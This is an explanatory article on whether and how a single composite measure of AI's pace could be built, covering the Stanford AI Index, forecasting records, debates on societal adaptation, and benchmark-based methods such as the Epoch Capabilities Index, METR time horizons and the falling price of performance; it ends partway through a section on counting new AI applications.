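# Composite measures of how fast AI is changing society, and how one might be agreed on

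## What a composite measure of AI's pace is, and the case for one

A composite measure of AI's pace would be a single number for how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and spreading through society. Its makers would combine several measurements, such as how fast AI systems improve on tests and how fast people adopt them, using a rule they state in advance. Statisticians already publish composite measures on other subjects, the best known of which is probably the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by combining income, schooling and life expectancy. No such measure of AI's pace is generally accepted. The question gained practical importance in 2026, when over 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for tools to manage the speed of AI development.

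Each measurement that goes into a composite is a component. The alternative to combining components is a dashboard, which shows them separately, as a car's dashboard does with speed, fuel and engine temperature. For example, there might be four components, each expressed as a multiple of its baseline pace, meaning its average pace over an agreed reference period. If in one year AI systems improve at 3 times their baseline pace, new applications appear at 2 times, adoption grows at 2 times, and work changes at its baseline pace, the dashboard shows 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the simplest composite, a plain average, is 2.

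Pace is easy to confuse with level and acceleration. Suppose 20% of a country's workers use AI at the start of 2024, 30% a year later and 45% a year after that. Those percentages are levels. The pace is the change in the level per year: 10 percentage points in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Acceleration is the change in the pace, here 5 points. In proportional terms, however, adoption grew by half each year, so the pace was steady and there was no acceleration. Both descriptions are correct, so whoever builds a composite has to choose one for each component. The level can also be high while the pace is zero, as in a country where everybody already uses AI.

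### Better systems, wider use, changed lives

"AI progress in society" can mean that AI systems get better, that more people use them, or that lives and work change as a result. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), part of an annual series from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has figures on all three. It puts the best systems close to the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, up from 60% of that baseline a year earlier. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Studies find productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, while employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% from its 2024 level.

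These things can change at different speeds. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, went from 12% to about 66% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, yet their deployment is still in single digits in almost every business function. The evidence that AI caused a change is also stronger for some figures than for others. A test score measures the AI system directly, while a fall in the employment of young programmers has several possible causes. That this fall occurred in the same occupation as AI's productivity gains is suggestive at best. The evidence is therefore weakest for the changes people care about most, which is a problem for anyone who wants to include them in a formula.

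### From Shoham's proposal to the 2026 AI Index

The idea of tracking AI with a standing set of figures goes back to Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist. In *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) argued that researchers owed the public clear information about which areas of AI were progressing "and at what pace", and about whether AI would raise productivity, lengthen lives or eliminate jobs. He expected opinions to diverge, but wanted people to be able to argue from the same facts.

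The first AI Index was published in late 2017 as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term Stanford project. The launch announcement, Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, likened it to gross domestic product and the S&P 500. That comparison was generous, because those are single numbers and the index was a set of at least 18 separate measures, from course enrolments to media mentions. Shoham more modestly claimed that people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI and would now have something to check against.

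According to Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, the plan for the AI Index had three dimensions: the volume of AI activity, technological progress and societal impact. The first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), covered the first two most fully. The institute's outline of the report describes "how much" measures, such as conference attendance and venture investment, and "how good" measures, such as how well computers understand images or prove theorems, but has no section on societal impact.

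Some of the launch findings also show why pace needs a fixed unit of time. Stanford News reported that the number of active AI startups had risen 14-fold since 2000 and venture investment sixfold, that AI publishing had risen ninefold in 20 years, and that enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine learning course had risen 45-fold in 30 years. Yearly growth was about 17% for startups, 11% for investment, 12% for publishing and 14% for enrolment, so the 45-fold and sixfold rises happened at similar rates over different periods.

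The 2017 team tried a composite, an exploratory "AI Vibrancy Index" that merged trends from academia and industry into one figure for how lively the field was. A later Stanford product, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, scores 36 countries. The main report has no overall number. Its 2026 edition, the ninth, is still a collection of separate measurements, with chapters on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. The co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, write in their introduction that the data "does not point in a single direction".

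Composite numbers about AI are common. Puerta Pereira compared nine AI indexes and found that all but Stanford's main report and the European Commission's AI Watch have an overall score, and that those seven all score countries. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, averages digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation into a figure between 0 and 1 for each of 174 countries. A finance minister can use it to compare her country's readiness with its neighbours', but not to find out how fast AI as a whole is moving. A country could keep the same rank for a decade however much AI changed in that time.

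### The case for combining several measurements

The simplest reason to combine measures is that single measures disagree, so the choice of one partly determines the answer. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released fewer notable AI models in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests a slowdown, but the computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model read analogue clocks correctly about half the time. "Adopted" can also mean very little, which helps explain how 88% of organisations have adopted AI when the figure for AI agents is in single digits.

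Disagreement of this sort is a good reason not to rely on one measure, but a weaker reason to average them. The average of two different thermometer readings is a sensible guess at the temperature if both thermometers are in the same room, but not if one is in an oven and the other in a fridge. The makers of a composite have to argue that its components have enough in common to be worth averaging.

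A composite can also make the pace of change easier to communicate. One figure is easy to follow over time, attracts press coverage and helps people agree that something needs doing. Policymakers can also look at its parts to find which dimension is lagging. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a composite measure of who holds power over AI, and they cite the influence on policy of the Human Development Index and the standard index of market concentration. All this is evidence that composites have influence, but a bad one would have influence too.

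Forecasters also need a clearly defined measure of AI's pace, because a forecast can be right or wrong only about something definite. At present they forecast different aspects of it separately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, begun in June 2025, whose members answer questions about AI progress, AI in science and adoption in separate survey waves. The panel includes superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament.

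In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen months. The errors also varied a good deal depending on what was being forecast.

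| Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
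| AI-assisted share of work tasks | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd was more optimistic than most on both tests, so the typical forecast missed by more than his did. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation of the result could take several years.

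The forecasts in the table missed by a huge margin on capability, by a moderate one on use and revenue, and not at all on the economy at large. People who said AI would move faster than expected were right about the systems, while people who said life would go on much as before were right about the economy. Without an agreed overall measure, both groups can claim to have been right. A composite would at least make them bet on the same thing, although it is hard to decide how much each component should count, and that decision would strongly affect who won.

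Todd chose the predictions on his list in retrospect, so they are not a fair sample of everything people predicted. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a milder picture. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Todd's own trouble came partly from the difference between points and proportions, which also makes adoption in the invented country look either steady or accelerating. He writes that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be the same "size" of step as one from 10% to 20%.

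### A limit on how fast society can adapt

Some people want to know AI's pace because they suspect that society can absorb only so much of it. Cleo Nardo argued in 2023 that an economy adjusts slowly to a new technology, through prices, wages, hiring and investment. Contracts bind people, students spend three to six years at university, and workers change jobs every five to ten. Until the economy has adjusted, in Nardo's view, a better model brings more disruption but little more benefit, because the benefit is limited mainly by how slowly firms reorganise. Nardo guessed that absorbing the original ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, would take five to ten years, but GPT-4 came out about three months after it.

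Nardo concluded that AI should slow down, and proposed that the computing power used to train the largest models grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a figure that Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, had suggested. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit is a factor of 10^0.2 a year, or growth of about 58%, which is a doubling every 18 months. On this schedule GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would have arrived in March 2029. Stanford HAI reports that the computing power behind notable models grows 3.3-fold a year, or 0.52 orders of magnitude. One year of growth at that rate would take about 2.6 years under the limit, though the comparison is rough because the Stanford figure is for total computing power, not the largest single training run.

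The most damaging of several objections from readers of the proposal is that adjustments to successive models overlap. A firm that adopts AI late skips the older versions, much as developing countries skipped landlines for mobile phones, so GPT-4 doesn't need its own five to ten years of adjustment on top of GPT-3.5's. Nardo replied that the first industrial countries would have suffered less had the change taken about twice as long, and offered rough guesses: GPT-3.5 might move 10% of labour into different work, and GPT-4 a further 4%. These guesses support the objection more than Nardo's reply. If both adjustments run together over five to ten years, GPT-4 raises the share of labour that changes work each year from between 1% and 2% to between 1.4% and 2.8%, which is less than the doubling that a second shock of the same size would cause.

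Another reader doubted that the benefits wait for the economy to settle. Programmers and writers would gain from a better model within a month of its release. Perhaps they would, came the answer, but people who follow AI closely are a poor guide to everyone else, who may take years. Others warned that a country which held back would soon face rivals that hadn't, or thought that no pace would be slow enough, since displaced service workers have no new sector to move into. (People made the same prediction about steam engines, as somebody pointed out.)

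Nobody in the exchange had a measurement of how fast people were adapting. If a limit exists, it applies to things like moving workers between jobs, which training compute affects only very indirectly. A developer could stay under 0.2 orders of magnitude and still cause major upheaval with a better algorithm, or exceed it and cause very little. Testing Nardo's claim would require measuring how fast capability grows and how fast work changes in comparable units.

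### Capability or use: the Cotra–Narayanan disagreement

Nardo sees a danger that AI will outrun society, whereas Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks society holds AI back. He debated this with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). He argues that an AI that books travel, for example, will meet odd cases its developers did not foresee, and will have to learn many of them by doing real tasks inside real organisations. That takes time, and customers will be slow to volunteer where mistakes are expensive. He therefore expects that "no matter what happens inside AI companies", the effects on everyone else will be gradual, over decades.

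Cotra worries that AI companies may not need the outside world for long. They could train systems on games, code and simulations, use them mainly to speed up AI research, and put only minimal effort into products. If the skills transfer, the systems they eventually released would be far more flexible than anything the public had seen, and the change would feel sudden. She also pointed out that she and Narayanan were asking about different moments. He was asking when AI will have transformed every last job, which will take a long time because the most cautious adopters, in medicine and law, set the pace. She was asking about the first explosive consequence, which could come sooner because it has to start in only one place and people who misuse AI don't wait for regulators.

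They were unusually willing to say what would change their minds. Narayanan said a reliable shopping or wedding-planning agent would, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, and so would any real-world skill that developers had built mostly in the lab. A general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would also have been "a big shift".

The forecasting record since then does not settle the disagreement between Narayanan and Cotra. AI capability has advanced much faster than predicted, while GDP and employment have barely changed. Narayanan can take this as the gap between capability and adoption that he expected. But Cotra expected it too, because she thinks the effects come late, so a quiet economy in the meantime does not reassure her.

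This disagreement affects what a composite should include. If it consisted mostly of adoption and employment figures, it would stay low throughout Cotra's scenario, until it was too late to be useful. A composite made up mostly of test scores would, if Narayanan is right, give false alarms year after year. Narayanan asked people who want to intervene in AI development for "some continuous measure we can observe" that is tied to the real world. Cotra suggested looking inside the AI companies, using trials of how much AI raises their own staff's output, records of how they use it, and evidence of how far they let it make decisions and move money. Narayanan said that rapid growth there would substantially change his views. This internal evidence is the one component both of them would want, but outsiders cannot collect it without the companies' help.

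### The case for a dashboard, and the reply

Someone who opposes any composite could use most of this to argue against one. In the invented year described earlier, the four components were 3, 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 2. A year of 5, 1, 1 and 1 also averages 2. In the first year, AI is advancing on most fronts at once. In the second, laboratories are racing ahead while use and work change no faster than usual, which is the situation that frightens Cotra. The average hides this difference, however carefully the components are scaled.

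Todd cites an estimate, itself a composite of sorts, that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. On its own, the estimate suggests a world running somewhat behind the scenario. But revenue was well ahead of it: the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Kim and colleagues favour a composite, but they repeat the warnings in the standard handbook on such measures, from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that a poor one can mislead policymakers, invite simplistic conclusions and hide failures. Gil and Perrault simply tell readers of the AI Index to explore the data and decide for themselves.

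A legislator who must vote on whether AI is moving too fast has to turn nine chapters into a yes or a no. She will give some figures more weight than others without writing the weights down, so nobody will be able to check them or see how different weights would have changed her answer. Her opponent will do the same with other weights. If both wrote their weights down, they could see that they disagree about the weights and not about the facts, which would be useful.

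A rule to act when any one component passes 4 is also a composite, though a defender of dashboards may propose it as an alternative to an average. It uses the highest reading instead of the mean, which gives 3 for the first year and 5 for the year of 5, 1, 1 and 1. The rule is sensible, and it would catch the second of those years. Once people have to act on a dashboard, they must choose a rule and decide whether to state it openly.

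The makers of a composite can and should publish every component beside it, since a reader who sees only a composite value of 2 cannot tell which kind of year it was. People may not look at the components, though. Most of those who quote GDP growth have never opened the tables behind it, and there is little reason to expect them to be more careful with a headline number for AI.

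## Measuring how fast AI systems improve

In the invented year above, AI systems improved at 3 times their baseline pace. Calculating such a figure for a real year requires measuring what the best systems could do at its start and end. The obvious tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored from 0% to 100%, but most benchmarks measure progress well for only a short time.

### How benchmarks wear out

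MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, can no longer measure much improvement in AI systems. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Gains fell from about 14 points a year up to 2023 to 2 points a year afterwards because models were nearing the highest score they could reach. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Researchers call this saturation, and it can be mistaken for a dramatic slowdown in AI progress. The test also reveals little at the bottom of the scale, where guessing scores 25% and GPT-2 did little better, with 32.4%.

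Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. FrontierMath, with a best score of 94%, is already nearly saturated. Researchers respond with harder tests. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, helped write Humanity's Last Exam, on which the top score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. But a new test doesn't continue the old series, because nobody can tell from the scores alone how much harder it is, or how 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam compares with 90.2% on MMLU. A measure of pace needs several years of data just to establish a baseline, so it needs a way to link tests of different difficulty.

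### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins them

Examiners have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. They use a method called item response theory, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied to AI. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if each of them shares a test with some third model. Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which rests on one equation:

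score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is 0 and the expected score is 50%.

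Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. On WeirdML, the slope times this gap, α(C − D), is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368. Since e^(−0.368) is 0.692, the expected score is 1/1.692, or 59%. On ARC-AGI, the same calculation gives 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966 and an expected score of 72%. A model with a capability of 140 would be expected to score 39% on WeirdML and about 25% on ARC-AGI. Ten points of capability therefore add 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

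The equation can also be solved for capability. If p is the score, then C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α, so a model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI has a capability of about 145.4 + 1.386/0.21 = 152. Saturation makes these estimates less reliable. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 50% to 60% adds 1.9 points of capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% adds 3.3, and a handful of questions could account for that rise. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

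A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. In the original study, these were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit also determines, in effect, how much each benchmark counts. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if every C and D rises by ten points, or if every C and D doubles and every α halves. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

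According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched on 4 November 2026 to a Bayesian method that gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. Neither version uses release dates or computing power, so neither forces the index to grow steadily.

The equation assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but that they wanted to see how well the simplest approach would work. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predicted results account for about 81% of the variation in actual ones. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted at repairing software and Gemini models on a test that involves images.

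Adding people to the scale causes more trouble. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most humans are nearly perfect at ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while for many models the reverse is true. No single number can produce both orderings, so that project uses four. This matters less for a measure of pace, which compares models with earlier models, but it matters a good deal to anyone drawing conclusions about jobs from an ECI score. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave the two top-scoring models on its index tasks from its own office, and neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

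### From 8 points a year to 15

To measure pace, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest ECI to date when they were released. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and chose the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

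To test how much this depended on particular models, Epoch AI refitted the lines to random samples of the data. The middle 90% of results had an earlier pace of 6 to 11 points a year, a later pace of 13 to 18, and a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The date of the break ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also penalised the two-line version for its extra flexibility. It still scored better in 80% to 90% of samples, depending on the penalty. This is fairly strong evidence that progress accelerated, but the size of the acceleration remains uncertain. The exact date deserves very little weight, and as Epoch AI notes, a real acceleration may be continuous, with no single break.

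Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted results over the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon (described below) and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine a growth rate.

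The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use those checks in training, so progress in areas such as legal advice may not have sped up.

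A newer estimate from Epoch AI is that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data, puts the best model at 174, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025 put GPT-4 at 125.8. Scores can differ like this even when the models haven't changed, because each new fit can change the scores of old models as well as new ones. The difference here is almost 4 points, or nearly half a year of progress at the earlier pace.

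### Claude Mythos Preview: 1.86 times or 4.28 times

Anthropic used the same approach to check whether its own progress was accelerating, and reported the result in the system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Its version of the index includes many internal benchmarks, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, whereas Epoch AI had searched for the best breakpoint.

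With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a speed-up of 1.86 times. Moving the break to Claude Opus 4.6 increases the speed-up to 4.28 times, with growth rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The results differ mainly in the later pace, because the second depends almost entirely on one step, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which took two months. If Anthropic had needed four months to reach the same score, the slope would have been about half as steep and the speed-up a little over 2 times.

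Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored lower. The company estimated that it was about 1 point above the old trend line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At the old pace of 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. "Five months ahead of schedule" and "progress more than four times as fast" both describe Mythos Preview, but the first is safer until several more models score above the trend line.

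Anthropic acknowledged the other weaknesses. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score had wide error bars. A different, equally reasonable set of benchmarks could also have made the jump look bigger or smaller. Nor does a bend in the line show what caused it. Anthropic attributed this one to human research. Its staff reported that the new model made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because research also needs computing power.

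### METR's time horizon

An ECI point has no meaning outside the ECI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, measures capability in human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the agent is predicted to complete with a 50% chance of success, where length is the time a human expert takes to do the task.

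METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for the rest. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

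A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The horizon also doesn't mean that the AI can do half of everything a professional does in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

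Lee gives the horizon as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months) and have grown about tenfold a year since (doubling every 3.6 months). It predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once the kind of training behind reasoning models takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly.

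It will be hard to tell from METR's data whether that happens. When a model passes nearly every task, its score on an ordinary benchmark levels off near the maximum, but its time horizon becomes almost impossible to estimate, because there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate falls. METR gave a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, only 19 tasks in the suite took people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

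METR's own revisions have had similar effects. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, making the measured trend steeper. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the group corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

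In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the page listed no later update as of 6 October. So the best-known chart of AI progress does not extend to the strongest models. METR could add longer tasks, but a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 at its minimum rate of $50 an hour, and experienced programmers with jobs can rarely spare four weeks. A composite that depended on the time horizon would therefore lose that component just when capability was rising fastest.

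### An index that takes in new tasks

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, deal with saturation the way stock market indices deal with companies that disappear. Their Aggregate State of the Art Index adds new tasks as researchers invent them, and old ones gradually drop out. It uses 8,858 combinations of a task and a data set, such as translating a particular collection of English sentences into German.

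The index rises whenever researchers set a record by beating the best known result on a task. Suppose that on one day they beat the record by 10% on a task with 30 published results and by 4% on a task with 10. The average improvement, weighted by the number of published results, is (30 × 10% + 10 × 4%)/40 = 8.5%. Multiplying this by the number of records that day, 2, and dividing by the number of tasks added to the database in the past year, say 50, gives a 0.34% rise in the index. These daily rises compound.

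Douglas and Verstyuk intend new tasks to count as progress in themselves. This is attractive because a field that takes on new problems is advancing even if its scores on the old ones don't improve. It is less clear how much new tasks count, because the formula compares each result with the previous best, and a new task doesn't have one. Meanwhile, the new task increases the number that every other record is divided by. The index doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, whereas AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years over the long run.

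A more basic difficulty is that the percentage improvement the formula gives depends on whether the database records accuracy or error rate. When a model goes from 98% to 99% correct, the formula gives an improvement of about 1% if the database records accuracy, but 50% if it records the error rate, which has fallen from 2% to 1%.

### Capability has no natural unit

The problem with percentages is one case of a general objection to all these measures. Two metres is twice as long as one metre whichever ruler is used, but there is no comparable fact about how much more capable one model is than another. Measuring pace requires comparing the sizes of improvements, and a test which shows that model B is better than model A, and C better than B, can't by itself show that the step from B to C is as large as the step from A to B.

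The size of a step on the ECI depends on the logistic curve. Epoch AI chose that curve because it is standard and roughly matches the data, but other S-shaped curves might match about as well and would space the models differently. IQ has the same limitation. People with an IQ of 130 do better on the tests than people with an IQ of 115, but it isn't clear what it would mean for that gap to equal the one between 85 and 100.

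The measured acceleration in time horizons depends heavily on the choice of scale. On Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes between March 2023 and December 2024, and reached 12 hours by February 2026. The second period was about 28 times as fast as the first in minutes gained per year, but 1.9 times as fast in doublings per year. If the first period supplied the baseline pace, the capability component could therefore be either 28 or 1.9, both correctly calculated from the same data.

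Most people would choose doublings, and there is a decent argument for it. If hours were the right unit, the ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6, with 12, would have brought more progress than the whole history of computing up to then. Problems that are somewhat harder also tend to take people many times longer, so a steady increase in ability could produce exponential growth in hours. But this is a judgement about which answer looks sensible. METR's data don't contain it. (Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has a definite unit too, and it raises the same question of whether halving it doubles anything that matters.)

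### Whether two measures share one fault

The ECI and the time horizon both show faster progress from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. The two measures are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of faster progress than it would be if they were.

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. The newer benchmarks also separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The ECI equation allows for different slopes but assumes that every benchmark follows the same type of S-shaped curve, which real benchmarks do only approximately.

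METR's tasks also range from short single actions at the easy end to long chains of actions at the hard end, and the best models moved from one to the other at about the same time. A small improvement in each step has a larger effect on a whole chain. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, and at 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady progress could therefore have bent both lines upwards in 2024, because the best models were now being tested on a different kind of task.

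WeirdML has a shallow slope and did not accelerate. This could be because the acceleration is an artefact of the tests, or because developers had not trained for WeirdML's setting, as Epoch AI argues. We can't tell which from the WeirdML results alone.

Defenders of the ECI can point to its agreement with a separate measure, METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that ECI scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those time horizons, while a typical single benchmark accounts for 62%. An arbitrary scale would be unlikely to match human working time that closely. This is good evidence that the two scales have similar spacing, but weak evidence against the criticism that they share a fault, since a shared fault would also make them agree.

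A better reply is that an ECI point gained after April 2024 would have to be worth only about half as much as one gained before to cancel Epoch AI's finding completely. That could have happened, but nobody has yet shown that it did, and it would be a large error for a change in the mix of tests to produce. Most likely, AI systems did begin to improve faster around 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, but "almost twice as fast" is true only on the scales that people happen to use. Anyone who includes capability in a composite measure will therefore have to state which scale they used and justify it.

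### The falling price of a given score

Price does have a natural unit, so a fall from ten dollars to one is unambiguously tenfold. One can therefore measure progress by fixing a score and tracking how much the cheapest model that reaches it costs. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, or halves about every three months.

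Individual prices can fall much faster than that. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a general rate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold for one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. The estimates differ partly because some studies track the price of a token, the small piece of text by which developers charge, and others track the cost of a correct answer. These two measures can diverge because a model with cheap tokens may use many of them per answer.

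So using a natural unit has not led to an agreed number, though the disagreements are now ordinary ones about which price and which score to use. The measure still depends on benchmarks. If developers train a small, cheap model for one test, the price of the score falls further than the price of the ability the test was meant to measure.

Price also doesn't capture advances at the frontier. The first model to do something new has no earlier price to compare with, so a sudden jump in what AI can do doesn't change the measure until a cheaper model can do the same. A laboratory could spend heavily to advance the frontier while older abilities became cheaper at the usual rate, or the frontier could stall while last year's best model became cheap enough for every small business. A composite that included only price or only frontier ability would miss one of these cases.

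## Counting new applications of AI

A better AI system changes little until somebody uses it, so a composite also needs a component for new applications. This component would be the number of applications that appeared in a year divided by the baseline pace, and the hard part of calculating it is deciding what to count.

### A use, a product or a deployment

Suppose a company sells a program that summarises doctors' notes. Forty hospitals buy it, and fifteen of them also use it to draft discharge letters. If an application is a product, meaning something people can buy or download, there is one application. If it is a use, meaning a purpose that AI serves, there are two. If it is a deployment, meaning one organisation using one product for one purpose, there are 55. If a rival releases a near-copy, the number of products doubles but the number of uses stays at two.

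Counting deployments comes close to measuring adoption, which is a separate component. Most people who talk about new applications probably mean uses, but uses are harder to tell apart than products, which have names and launch dates. For example, drafting a referral letter may or may not be a different use from drafting a discharge letter.

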